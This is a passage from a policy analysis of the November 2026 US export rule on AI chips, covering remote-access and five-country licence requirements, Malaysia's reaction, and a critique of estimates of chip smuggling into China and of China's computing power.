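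BIS gives the risk of diversion as its reason, calling that risk "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in the background section. "Higher-than-normal" compares these countries with others, while "unacceptable" is a judgement about how much risk the United States should accept.

The public evidence of diversion is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia, where Megaspeed operates. ABC News reports that the Singapore government confirmed, in the week before the rule, that it had investigated the company over "potential false declarations". Much of the trade between Inspur's Californian affiliate and Southeast Asia is instead evidence for the remote-access requirement, because using servers remotely is not diversion.

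The smuggling prosecutions do not explain the whole list. They offer little support for including Brazil, and both the American and Taiwanese indictments describe routes through Japan, which BIS left out. BIS may have intelligence about Brazil that it cannot publish. It may also have judged that Japan's own export controls reduce the risk, or that diverted chips are a small share of the many Japan buys.

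Adding Brazil might also be a precaution, since the Carnegie Endowment had predicted that smugglers might move on to Latin America. But Carnegie also named India, which is not on the list.

### The exclusion for American companies

Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement as long as the seller files reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

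If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one are both building data centers in Johor, the American company can take delivery as soon as its chips are ready, while the Malaysian one has to wait for a licence. Customers who want computing power quickly therefore have a reason to choose the American company, even if the Malaysian one has better security.

BIS can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, which is a sensible reason to treat the two differently. But Supermicro's case suggests that a US headquarters does not prove a company is reliable. The wording may also leave a loophole, because it covers a company headquartered in the United States *or* with an American ultimate parent. A Californian company with a Malaysian owner therefore seems to qualify. If the owner were Chinese, the older headquarters test would still require a licence, provided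 the exporter discovered who the owner was.

The exclusion does not cover remote access. If the American company in Johor rents 800 H100s to Chinese developers, its supplier needs a licence just as the Malaysian company's supplier would.

The rule also affects chip designers in the five countries. A factory or packaging company must presume that any advanced processor it handles is a restricted AI chip unless the company can show otherwise. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is in a country where AI chips need a licence. A Singapore company that designs processors for purposes other than AI may therefore find it harder to get them made.

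### How the two requirements work together

This table applies both requirements to five transactions. In each of them, the seller knows only what the buyer has told it.

| Transaction | Remote-access requirement | Five-country requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A Thai bank buys 80 H100s for its own use | No licence | Licence |
| An American cloud company in Malaysia buys 800 H100s and says that it will rent them to a Chinese developer | Licence | No licence, but reports |
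| A Japanese front company buys 800 H100s, says they are for Japanese customers and smuggles them to China | No licence | No licence |
| An Indonesian front company does the same | No licence | Licence |
| A Chinese developer rents 800 H100s in Virginia | No licence | No licence |

The Japanese and Indonesian front companies tell the same lie, but only the Indonesian one has to apply for a licence. A company can evade the remote-access requirement by deceiving the seller, but officials reviewing a licence application can look for information that a seller could not find, such as intelligence about the buyer's owners.

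The five-country requirement therefore helps enforce the remote-access requirement in those countries. When a Malaysian data center needs a licence for every advanced chip, BIS can ask who its customers are before it receives any. In Portugal, BIS learns about a Chinese customer only if the seller discovers the customer and applies for a licence, or if an investigation later finds the customer. For American-owned data centers in the five countries, BIS gets reports on the sales but does not approve them in advance.

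The work of checking also falls on different people. For remote access, companies do most of it. An exporter has to ask about its customer's customers, and a data center has to ask who owns its customers. Large cloud companies already know a good deal about the businesses that rent thousands of chips, so checking them is less demanding than checking every user of a chatbot.

Exporters to the five countries have a simple task, but officials have much more to do. BIS, already short of staff and money, must decide on orders from banks, universities and cloud companies that previously needed no licence. If applications pile up, a legitimate buyer may wait months for a decision, even though the review itself takes an official an hour.

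### Where buyers could go

Besides spreading its work across data centers, a Chinese company that wants to keep renting abroad could use chips too weak for the control list, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, which appear not to be covered. Its founders could also move its headquarters and parent company to another country. A real move would take the company outside the test, but BIS would have to decide whether, for example, a new office in Singapore was really the headquarters.

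Smugglers and lawful buyers can avoid the five-country requirement by going to another country. To discourage governments from welcoming them, BIS warns in the rule that countries which "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. BIS could also put individual companies on the Entity List or temporarily forbid exports to them.

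These threats give governments a reason to cooperate, but BIS needs to notice the evasion first. Adding a country also takes time, and buyers can stock up in the meantime. The commerce secretary's power to name new countries should shorten that delay, but it leaves the government of every other data-center hub unsure whether its country will be next.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has a lot at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Shares in companies that build and equip these sites fell after the rule was announced on 16 November. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), citing The Edge Malaysia, reports that one of them, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 percent the next day. A fall during one day's trading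 shows that investors were alarmed, but it doesn't measure how much business Malaysia will lose.

The Malaysian government's first reaction was to cooperate. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they would affect data centers that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once Washington formally told it what the rule required. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes calls for more guidance and support for affected companies.

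Malaysia was also planning its own review of chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies, a deputy minister told parliament (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Four days before the United States announced its rule, Johari had said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*). Such a law could give BIS the local records it lacks, if Malaysia agreed to share them.

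By 1 December Malaysia's government had become more critical. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

Anwar's position does not fit the rule well, because he accepted it for American companies, which can skip the five-country licence, and rejected it for the investors it burdens most. His objection also has little legal effect, since a Chinese investor in Johor still needs an American licence to buy H100s, even if Malaysia would welcome the purchase. But Malaysia can decide how much to help American investigators, and BIS will find it hard to check data centers there without that help.

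### Washington and Beijing

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step". He said in the committee's statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is broadly true of Blackwell chips but not of the H200, which BIS had been licensing for China since the winter.

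Other observers focused on who wrote the rule. BIS said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The credit came after a public dispute in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reports.

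The dispute could affect how the rule works. BIS will have to answer exporters' questions and decide on their applications under a rule that other departments wrote. It may therefore be less sure what the rule is meant to do and less committed to it.

The administration announced the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The timing was risky because the remote-access requirement, like the Affiliates Rule, applies to Chinese companies' business around the world, and Beijing had answered the Affiliates Rule with controls on rare earths within ten days. Case-by-case review gives Washington more room to bargain this time, because it can approve or delay licences without suspending the rule.

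### What BIS could still change

The rule is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies and governments can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster names the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for industry to raise.

A higher threshold would free small operators from investigating their customers' owners, but it would also let a Chinese company rent more chips from each of them. Counting everything that one Chinese company rents from all its suppliers could do more for security with less burden, because the company would no longer benefit from splitting its work among ten data centers. No single operator could calculate that total, so BIS would have to collect reports from all of them.

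The 90 days given to data centers with existing Chinese customers end on 17 February, 29 days after comments close. Unless BIS answers the comments unusually fast, these data centers will have to apply for licences, reduce their Chinese business or risk losing future supplies before they know whether the threshold will change.

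## What to measure, and how many chips get through

Whether 12 million TPP is the right threshold for remote access depends on what BIS wants the control to achieve. American officials and lawmakers have stated at least three aims for the AI controls, and a control can serve one while failing another.

### Three aims and their indicators

The oldest aim is military. Congress wrote in the 2018 export control act of the need to "preserve the qualitative military superiority of the United States". Merton, an American diplomat, writes in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that during both Trump's first term and Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department said its top aim was to keep American technology from helping China's military modernisation.

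Others describe a broader aim. Representative Greg Stanton, a Democrat, said the controls imposed since 2022 "were designed to constrain China's AI and high-end chip development", according to his office. That aim covers civilian developers too. A third aim is to stay ahead. BIS's mission statement includes promoting American technology leadership, and Representative Moolenaar said in a Select Committee on the CCP publication that the November 2026 rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

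| Aim | What to measure | How a different measure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Limit military use | The chips and models that China's armed forces and their suppliers use | China's total supply of chips could halve while the army still gets all it asks for |
| Slow advanced AI in China | The computing power Chinese developers can use, including rented chips, and what their best models can do | Smuggling could fall while developers rent more chips abroad |
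| Keep a lead | The gap between the best American and Chinese models | The gap could grow because American companies sped up, with no effect on China |

Costs matter as well. The economist Thomas Schelling defined export controls in 1958 as measures that weaken another country's military enough to justify their cost to the country imposing them. Merton cites commercial satellites, on which Congress tightened controls in its defence act for 1999 to keep technology from China. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. But that comparison starts four years before the tighter controls, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

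### Activity, leakage and outcome

Most published figures about export controls measure activity, such as licences, inspections, fines and arrests. These are easy to count because the government produces them itself, but they are poor evidence of results. BIS approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China in six months, but only a small share seem to have arrived, so anyone using licences to measure China's supply would have been badly wrong.

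Leakage is the number of chips that reach a forbidden place or user. Outcome is what the target can then do, such as how good a model it can train. Leakage can rise even while a control is working. Nvidia had sold China almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the American government required a licence for them in April 2025. Epoch AI thinks the requirement increased the incentive to smuggle. If smugglers replaced half the lost supply, leakage would rise, but China would still get fewer chips than before.

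Leakage is also harder to measure for a rule about users than for a rule about countries. A chip that enters China against the rules has crossed a border, where someone may have recorded it. But if a Chinese cloud company buys licensed H200s and lends them to a military contractor, there is no border crossing to record when the chips change hands.

### How BIS evaluates its own controls

The Foundations for Evidence-based Policymaking Act of 2018 requires federal agencies to list the questions they need to answer, the data and methods they will use, and the difficulties they expect. Coyne, who directed the Office of Technology Evaluation at BIS, set out how the bureau would apply the law to export controls in a 2025 presentation, *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*.

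Officials start by recording whether the United States acts alone or with allies, and whether the aim is to limit access to a technology or to promote it. Before a control takes effect, they study who makes the technology, what else could do the same job and whether foreign suppliers can provide it. Afterwards they ask three groups of questions:

- **Effectiveness.** Did the control end legal trade with the restricted countries? How far did it stop third parties from shipping there, and how much did it limit smuggling?
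- **Impact.** What happened to the rival's market share, research and investment, and to those of the United States and its allies?
- **Administration.** Did companies understand the rule, has enough time passed to see its effects, and how did licence applications change?

They can then revise the control or leave it alone.

The framework is sensible, but it fits country rules better than end-user rules. Ending legal trade with a country is a sign of success only if that was the goal. A control on military buyers should leave most legal trade in place, so officials would need a different test of whether it works.

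The measures of national security are also mostly measures of industry. Coyne listed the rival's market share, domestic development and investment, but no indicator of what its armed forces do with the technology or how capable its AI models are. An evaluation could therefore cover every item on the list without establishing whether the controls had met what Commerce called its most important aim.

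After BIS began controlling the extremely cold refrigeration systems used in quantum computers, American exports to China in the nearest customs category fell by 31.8 percent. Coyne, who cited this example, said it was too early to judge the control. The category covers parts for refrigerators and freezers in general, so its figures could not show whether the control had worked anyway.

### Little evidence from the Cold War

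The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for four decades, but Merton found little evidence about whether the controls worked. A congressional research office concluded in 1979 that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed about how much. The CIA was generally pessimistic about the controls, partly because US allies often did not join them and the Soviet Union could usually find substitutes within its own bloc.

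Even a large technology gap did not prove that export controls worked. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one. It judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. Soviet industry had trouble using even the technology it could buy. Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, and years later a survey found that 85 percent of design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

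The most famous violation also shows how hard it is to estimate the cost of leakage. The Soviet Union obtained $17 million of Japanese computer-controlled machine tools, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers. One estimate put the damage to the United States at $30 billion, but it relied mainly on the claim that the US Navy would have to replace all its nuclear submarines.

Merton considers Soviet lobbying against the controls perhaps the best indirect evidence that they hurt the Soviet Union. The evidence is weak, since a government may object to a restriction merely because it is insulting or inconvenient. The Soviet record is also a poor guide to China, whose companies are much better at using new technology than Soviet ones were. But the problem of attribution is the same. If Chinese AI models are behind American ones, that alone does not show that export controls are the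 reason.

### A bill to require a public assessment

Congress may order a more thorough study. Stanton and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill a week later (American Institute of Physics, *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, 2026), by a unanimous vote according to Stanton's office. In June, Stanton offered the same reporting requirement as an amendment to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

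The State Department's intelligence bureau would have 360 days to report on every American control on chips and chipmaking equipment destined for China. It would work with BIS and the Director of National Intelligence, and would have to publish the report online, though it could add a classified annex. For each control, the bureau would give the original aim and then the effects on:

- China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities
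- its ability to develop, make and acquire advanced chips
- its AI capabilities, including computing capacity and how much people use its models
- the revenue and market share of American companies, and whether any lost sales went to allied or Chinese competitors.

The bureau would then have to judge whether the control had met its stated national security aim and still met it. It would also list any controls that had harmed American industry without constraining China.

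The bill's study comes much closer than BIS's framework to measuring outcomes. With the State Department in the lead, BIS would also not be the main judge of its own rules. But the bill's sponsors state in its opening section that the controls are critical to national security and have affected China's military and AI development, which the study is supposed to determine. The bureau would also have to consult chip companies, which know the market well but have billions of dollars in sales at stake.

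The inventory might leave out relevant rules, because it covers chips "destined for" China, while the November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and Brazil applies to chips with other declared destinations. The bureau would also record whether each control concerns a technology, an end use or an end user. There is no category for controls that depend on the country, presumably because the whole study is about China.

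### What customs records can show

In the meantime, the most accessible evidence of leakage comes from trade statistics. Coyne presented figures for China's imports from Malaysia under Harmonized System code 8471.50, an international customs category that includes servers with AI chips. These imports rose about twelvefold, from $33.6 million in November 2023, just after BIS tightened its chip controls, to $405 million in December 2024.

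That is a striking increase, but it compares two single months, and monthly trade figures can fluctuate a lot. Imports from Vietnam under a separate code for computer parts rose from $334 million to $658 million over the same period. The presentation lists this as a 91.4 percent increase, but the correct figure from those two amounts is 97 percent.

The main weakness is that an ordinary web server and a server with eight restricted Nvidia chips can have the same customs code. The United States created a more specific code for graphics processors in January 2024, but it has helped only a little because most of Nvidia's chips never pass through the United States. The United States exported only $19.7 million worth of these processors to Malaysia in January 2025. In March, according to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia, up from $402 million a year earlier.

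Even that Taiwanese figure is uncertain. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts the March total at $2.4 billion, citing the same government agency. The agency may have revised its data, or the two outlets may have counted different products. TrendForce also reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024.

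Malaysia had lawful reasons to import so much hardware. Foreign companies were building data centers and servers there. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began assembling server racks in Johor in 2023, and Supermicro's new factory there could produce up to 5,000 racks a month (TrendForce, 2025). A surge of chips into Malaysia is therefore weak evidence of smuggling unless there is also evidence that the chips left the country.

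### Comparing both sides of the border

A better method is to compare the exporting country's records with the importing country's, which should roughly match. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, did this for servers in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

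Smuggling could produce this kind of gap. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials, and may do so by declaring servers as cheap components. The importer has much less to hide, since selling these chips is legal inside China. But China held up imports of H200s in 2026, which gives importers a reason to lie too and may make the comparison less useful in future.

At least some of the $3.2 billion has innocent explanations. Customs services often record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the destination known at the time. If a factory in Johor sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sells them to a company in Shanghai, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, though that could explain only a small part of a gap this large.

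The comparison can miss smuggling too. Servers do not add to the gap if a smuggler takes them through Vietnam, or if both sides of the border record them as something else. Smugglers have labelled shipments as tea or toys. If officials start watching one route closely, its figures may fall because the trade has moved to another.

If the whole gap consisted of smuggled H100s at $25,000 each, the price in two of the cases that Epoch AI collected, it would represent 128,000 chips. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, where many of the chips were newer, the gap would represent the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s.

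### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

Epoch AI's April 2026 study has a much larger central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through all routes by the end of 2025, or about a third of the AI computing power in China. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The figure covers only chips that reached China, not those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

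The researchers made two separate estimates and combined them. For each estimate, a computer repeatedly picked random values for the uncertain quantities, within ranges the researchers had chosen, and calculated a total each time.

To estimate how many chips left lawful supply chains, the researchers began with a dozen cases from indictments, a plea deal and news reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, with computing power equal to about 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations account for nearly 90 percent of that computing power, so the result depends heavily on two cases that no court had decided and that may overlap.

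The researchers then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated reports, assuming about 80 percent of what the reports alleged was accurate. They reduced it again for chips that may never have reached China. Finally, they scaled the result up to include undiscovered smuggling. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

**Chips on sale in China.** The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, when less reporting was available. It generally assumed that each dealer sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and it allowed for larger dealers during the months when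 China could not buy the H20.

For example, 75 dealers selling 2,000 chips each a year would sell 150,000. Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and users arrange the rest themselves, which would bring the total to about 183,000. But 38 dealers selling 204 chips each would sell fewer than 8,000, while 150 selling 12,000 each would sell 1.8 million. The number of chips per dealer is the least certain figure. Dealers may also sell to one another or advertise chips they do not have. This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

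Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random results from each, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases. The combined median was 660,000, closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the estimate with the lower median had more weight. This is because both estimates include a small chance of very high totals, and averaging them pulls the middle of the combined distribution upwards.

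Averaging also narrows the interval, perhaps too much. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound of either estimate alone, because an average is very low only if both estimates are low, which is unlikely if their errors are unrelated. But the errors may well be related, since five of the cases appear on both lists and both estimates rely on some of the same journalists. The lower bound of 180,000 from the diversion cases alone is probably a better guide to how small the total could be.

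Epoch AI also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. This claim is stronger than its own model supports, since the model's estimated chance of a total below 290,000 is about 5 percent.

### The share of smuggling that comes to light

The estimate from diversion cases depends most on the *detection rate*, the share of smuggled chips that an investigator or journalist eventually finds out about:

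total arrivals = arrivals in known cases ÷ detection rate

Nobody knows the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25 percent, based partly on research that puts the rate at about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than it resembles drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also reveals the earlier shipments. That argument is reasonable for a company that keeps accounts and sends messages about its orders, but less convincing for a shell company that closes after three shipments.

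Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, about half the number alleged. The table shows how the total changes if only the detection rate varies.

| Detection rate | Total that reached China | Never discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,500,000 | 1,350,000 |
| 25 percent | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 60 percent | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 80 percent | 187,500 | 37,500 |

The same evidence is consistent with a total of less than 200,000 or of 1.5 million. The table includes 60 percent because Epoch AI's page gives the upper bound for the rate as 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note. Using 60 percent instead of 80 raises the smallest plausible total in this example by a third but has little effect on the median or the highest totals.

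New cases do not necessarily change the estimated total much, because the detection rate may rise with them. If prosecutors uncovered another 50,000 chips, an analyst who kept the rate at 25 percent would add 200,000 chips to the estimate, while one who concluded that investigators had simply got better at finding old cases might add none.

### Other estimates

Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It modelled smuggling by shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers and by real cloud companies that buy large quantities from manufacturers and send some of them on to China.

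As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and added an estimate for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the medians.

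| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 |
| Chips, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025 | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| H100-equivalents, Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The yearly medians do not add up to the two-year medians, which is normal for lopsided distributions like these.

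The three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's dealer estimate uses CNAS's ranges. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the mistake would carry over into the others. The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents because of assumptions about the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

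Chip counts and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse when a figure is cited outside its original study. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That could be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents, which represent quite different amounts of computing power.

C4ADS used documents instead of a model and found far fewer chips. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which at $25,000 a chip would be a little over 500 chips. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

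These figures are consistent with the larger ones because C4ADS counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned. It would miss chips in servers that a smuggler declared as components, for example. C4ADS itself said that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

The 56 chips may still be more useful than the big estimates for judging whether the controls achieve their military aim, because the procurement records name the buyers, most of which had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. A total of 660,000 chips does not show how many went to the army and how many to civilian companies. But even the procurement records do not show what a university did with its chips after buying them.

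Researchers have also looked for evidence in the models themselves. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that they found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. This evidence does not depend on customs declarations, which can be false, and it is more relevant to the aim of slowing Chinese AI because it concerns chips that developers used. But it does not show how many chips they used, and a developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would presumably leave the same traces as one that smuggled them into China.

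### Why more seizures can mean more smuggling or less

Governments often point to seizures as evidence that enforcement is working. In June 2026 Malaysian customs announced seizing 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, worth 52.9 million ringgit and declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). On 15 October it intercepted another 30, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million). Officials believed the syndicate responsible was behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

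The number of servers seized is the number that smugglers send multiplied by the share that customs catches. If seizures double, either could have changed. These figures are invented:

| | Servers sent | Share caught | Seized | Reached China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10 percent | 100 | 900 |
| Second year, better enforcement | 1,000 | 20 percent | 200 | 800 |
| Second year, more smuggling | 2,000 | 10 percent | 200 | 1,800 |

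Customs reports 200 seizures in both versions of the second year, but more than twice as many servers reach China in one version as in the other.

A change in the law can also raise the count. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transit of advanced American AI chips only in 2025, so its officers had less reason to stop such shipments before then. The choice of unit matters too. The October seizure involved less than half as many servers as the June one but had almost the same value, perhaps because its servers contained newer chips.

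Black-market prices offer limited evidence of whether enforcement is improving. Better enforcement should make smuggled chips scarcer and more expensive. The price of H200 servers in China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. Better enforcement could explain this, but so could higher demand from Chinese companies.

Random inspections would be more informative. If officers opened one in every hundred server shipments, chosen at random, the share with false papers would be a fair estimate of the share among all server shipments. Seizures that follow a tip cannot provide this estimate, because the officers already suspected those shipments.

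CNAS proposed two other sources of data. Exporters and owners would notify BIS whenever a controlled chip left the United States, moved between foreign countries or changed hands, and owners abroad would periodically prove that their chips were not in China. BIS would then know how many chips should be outside China and how many could not be accounted for. Some of the missing chips would be broken or switched off, so the count would still need follow-up visits. It would also start with newly exported chips, so models would still be needed to estimate the hundreds of thousands that may already have reached China.

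## Effects on Chinese AI and on the exporting economies

Smuggled chips make up only part of the computing power that Chinese developers use. To judge what the controls changed, researchers have to count the other sources too, then compare the result with a *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the controls. Nobody can observe that, so every study relies on assumptions about it, and much of the disagreement over the controls comes from those assumptions.

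### China's computing power by source

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's compute from four sources, mostly through the end of 2025. The figures are in H100-equivalents, and the ranges are the newsletter's 90 percent intervals.

| Source | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
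| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

About 86 percent of the legal total came from chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed or modified to comply with the controls, such as the H800 and H20. The country rules left a large lawful trade in place but made the chips worse. The almost $18 billion that Chinese buyers spent on H20s would have bought 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each, which would have provided more than three times the computing power.

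That counterfactual assumes Nvidia had that many H100s to spare and that Chinese companies would have spent the same amount. It also overstates the loss for companies that mainly run trained models, because the H20's fast memory suits that work. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for running models.

The rental figure is the least certain of the four because it depends on guesses about individual clusters, especially one in Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle, and on a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. Some of the deals are public, including a $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s, or about 34,000 H100-equivalents, through a Japanese cloud provider (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If ChinaTalk's median is right, more than a third of the computing power available to China came through a channel that American rules generally left open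 until November 2026.

Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because signals take so long to travel between China and the data center. During training, chips mostly exchange data with others in the same data center, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. China's limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay, as a ChinaTalk reader pointed out.

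### A second estimate with the same answer

The next day, ChinaTalk published a separate estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand, so the match looks like strong confirmation.

It is much weaker than it looks. The second analyst estimated that China needs 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously to serve users. Assuming that 55 percent of deployed chips are busy at any moment, that takes about 431,000 chips. Another 128,000 for training brings the total to roughly 558,000. He then divided by 20 percent, his guess at the share of all China's chips that are working at a given time:

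558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

With 10 percent instead, the answer is 5.6 million, and with 30 percent it is 1.9 million.

The last step also appears to count idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes them. Dividing only the running chips, about 271,000 if training is averaged over the year, gives around 1.4 million. The two estimates may therefore agree by coincidence.

### Totals with and without rental

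Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they count different things. The table assumes a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, an Epoch AI figure that ChinaTalk uses.

| Estimate | Smuggled chips | Rented chips | China's total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips owned by Chinese companies | No | No | Just over 1 million | Just over 5 percent |
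| ChinaTalk, leaving out rental | Yes | No | 1.8 million | 9 percent |
| Epoch AI, implied by its smuggling study | Yes | No | Nearly 2 million | 10 percent |
| ChinaTalk, all sources | Yes | Yes | 2.8 million | 14 percent |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips add up to about 1.2 million, so the two sources roughly agree when they count the same things. The third row follows from Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips were about a third of China's total.

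A total that excludes rented chips better measures what country rules on physical shipments achieved, but rented chips have to be included when judging how much Chinese developers can do. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60 percent to China's computing power. ChinaTalk's figures imply 56 percent.

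These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### What Huawei can make

Chinese-made chips are the largest source of AI computing power inside China, and Huawei makes most of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, the share would be at most 6 percent.

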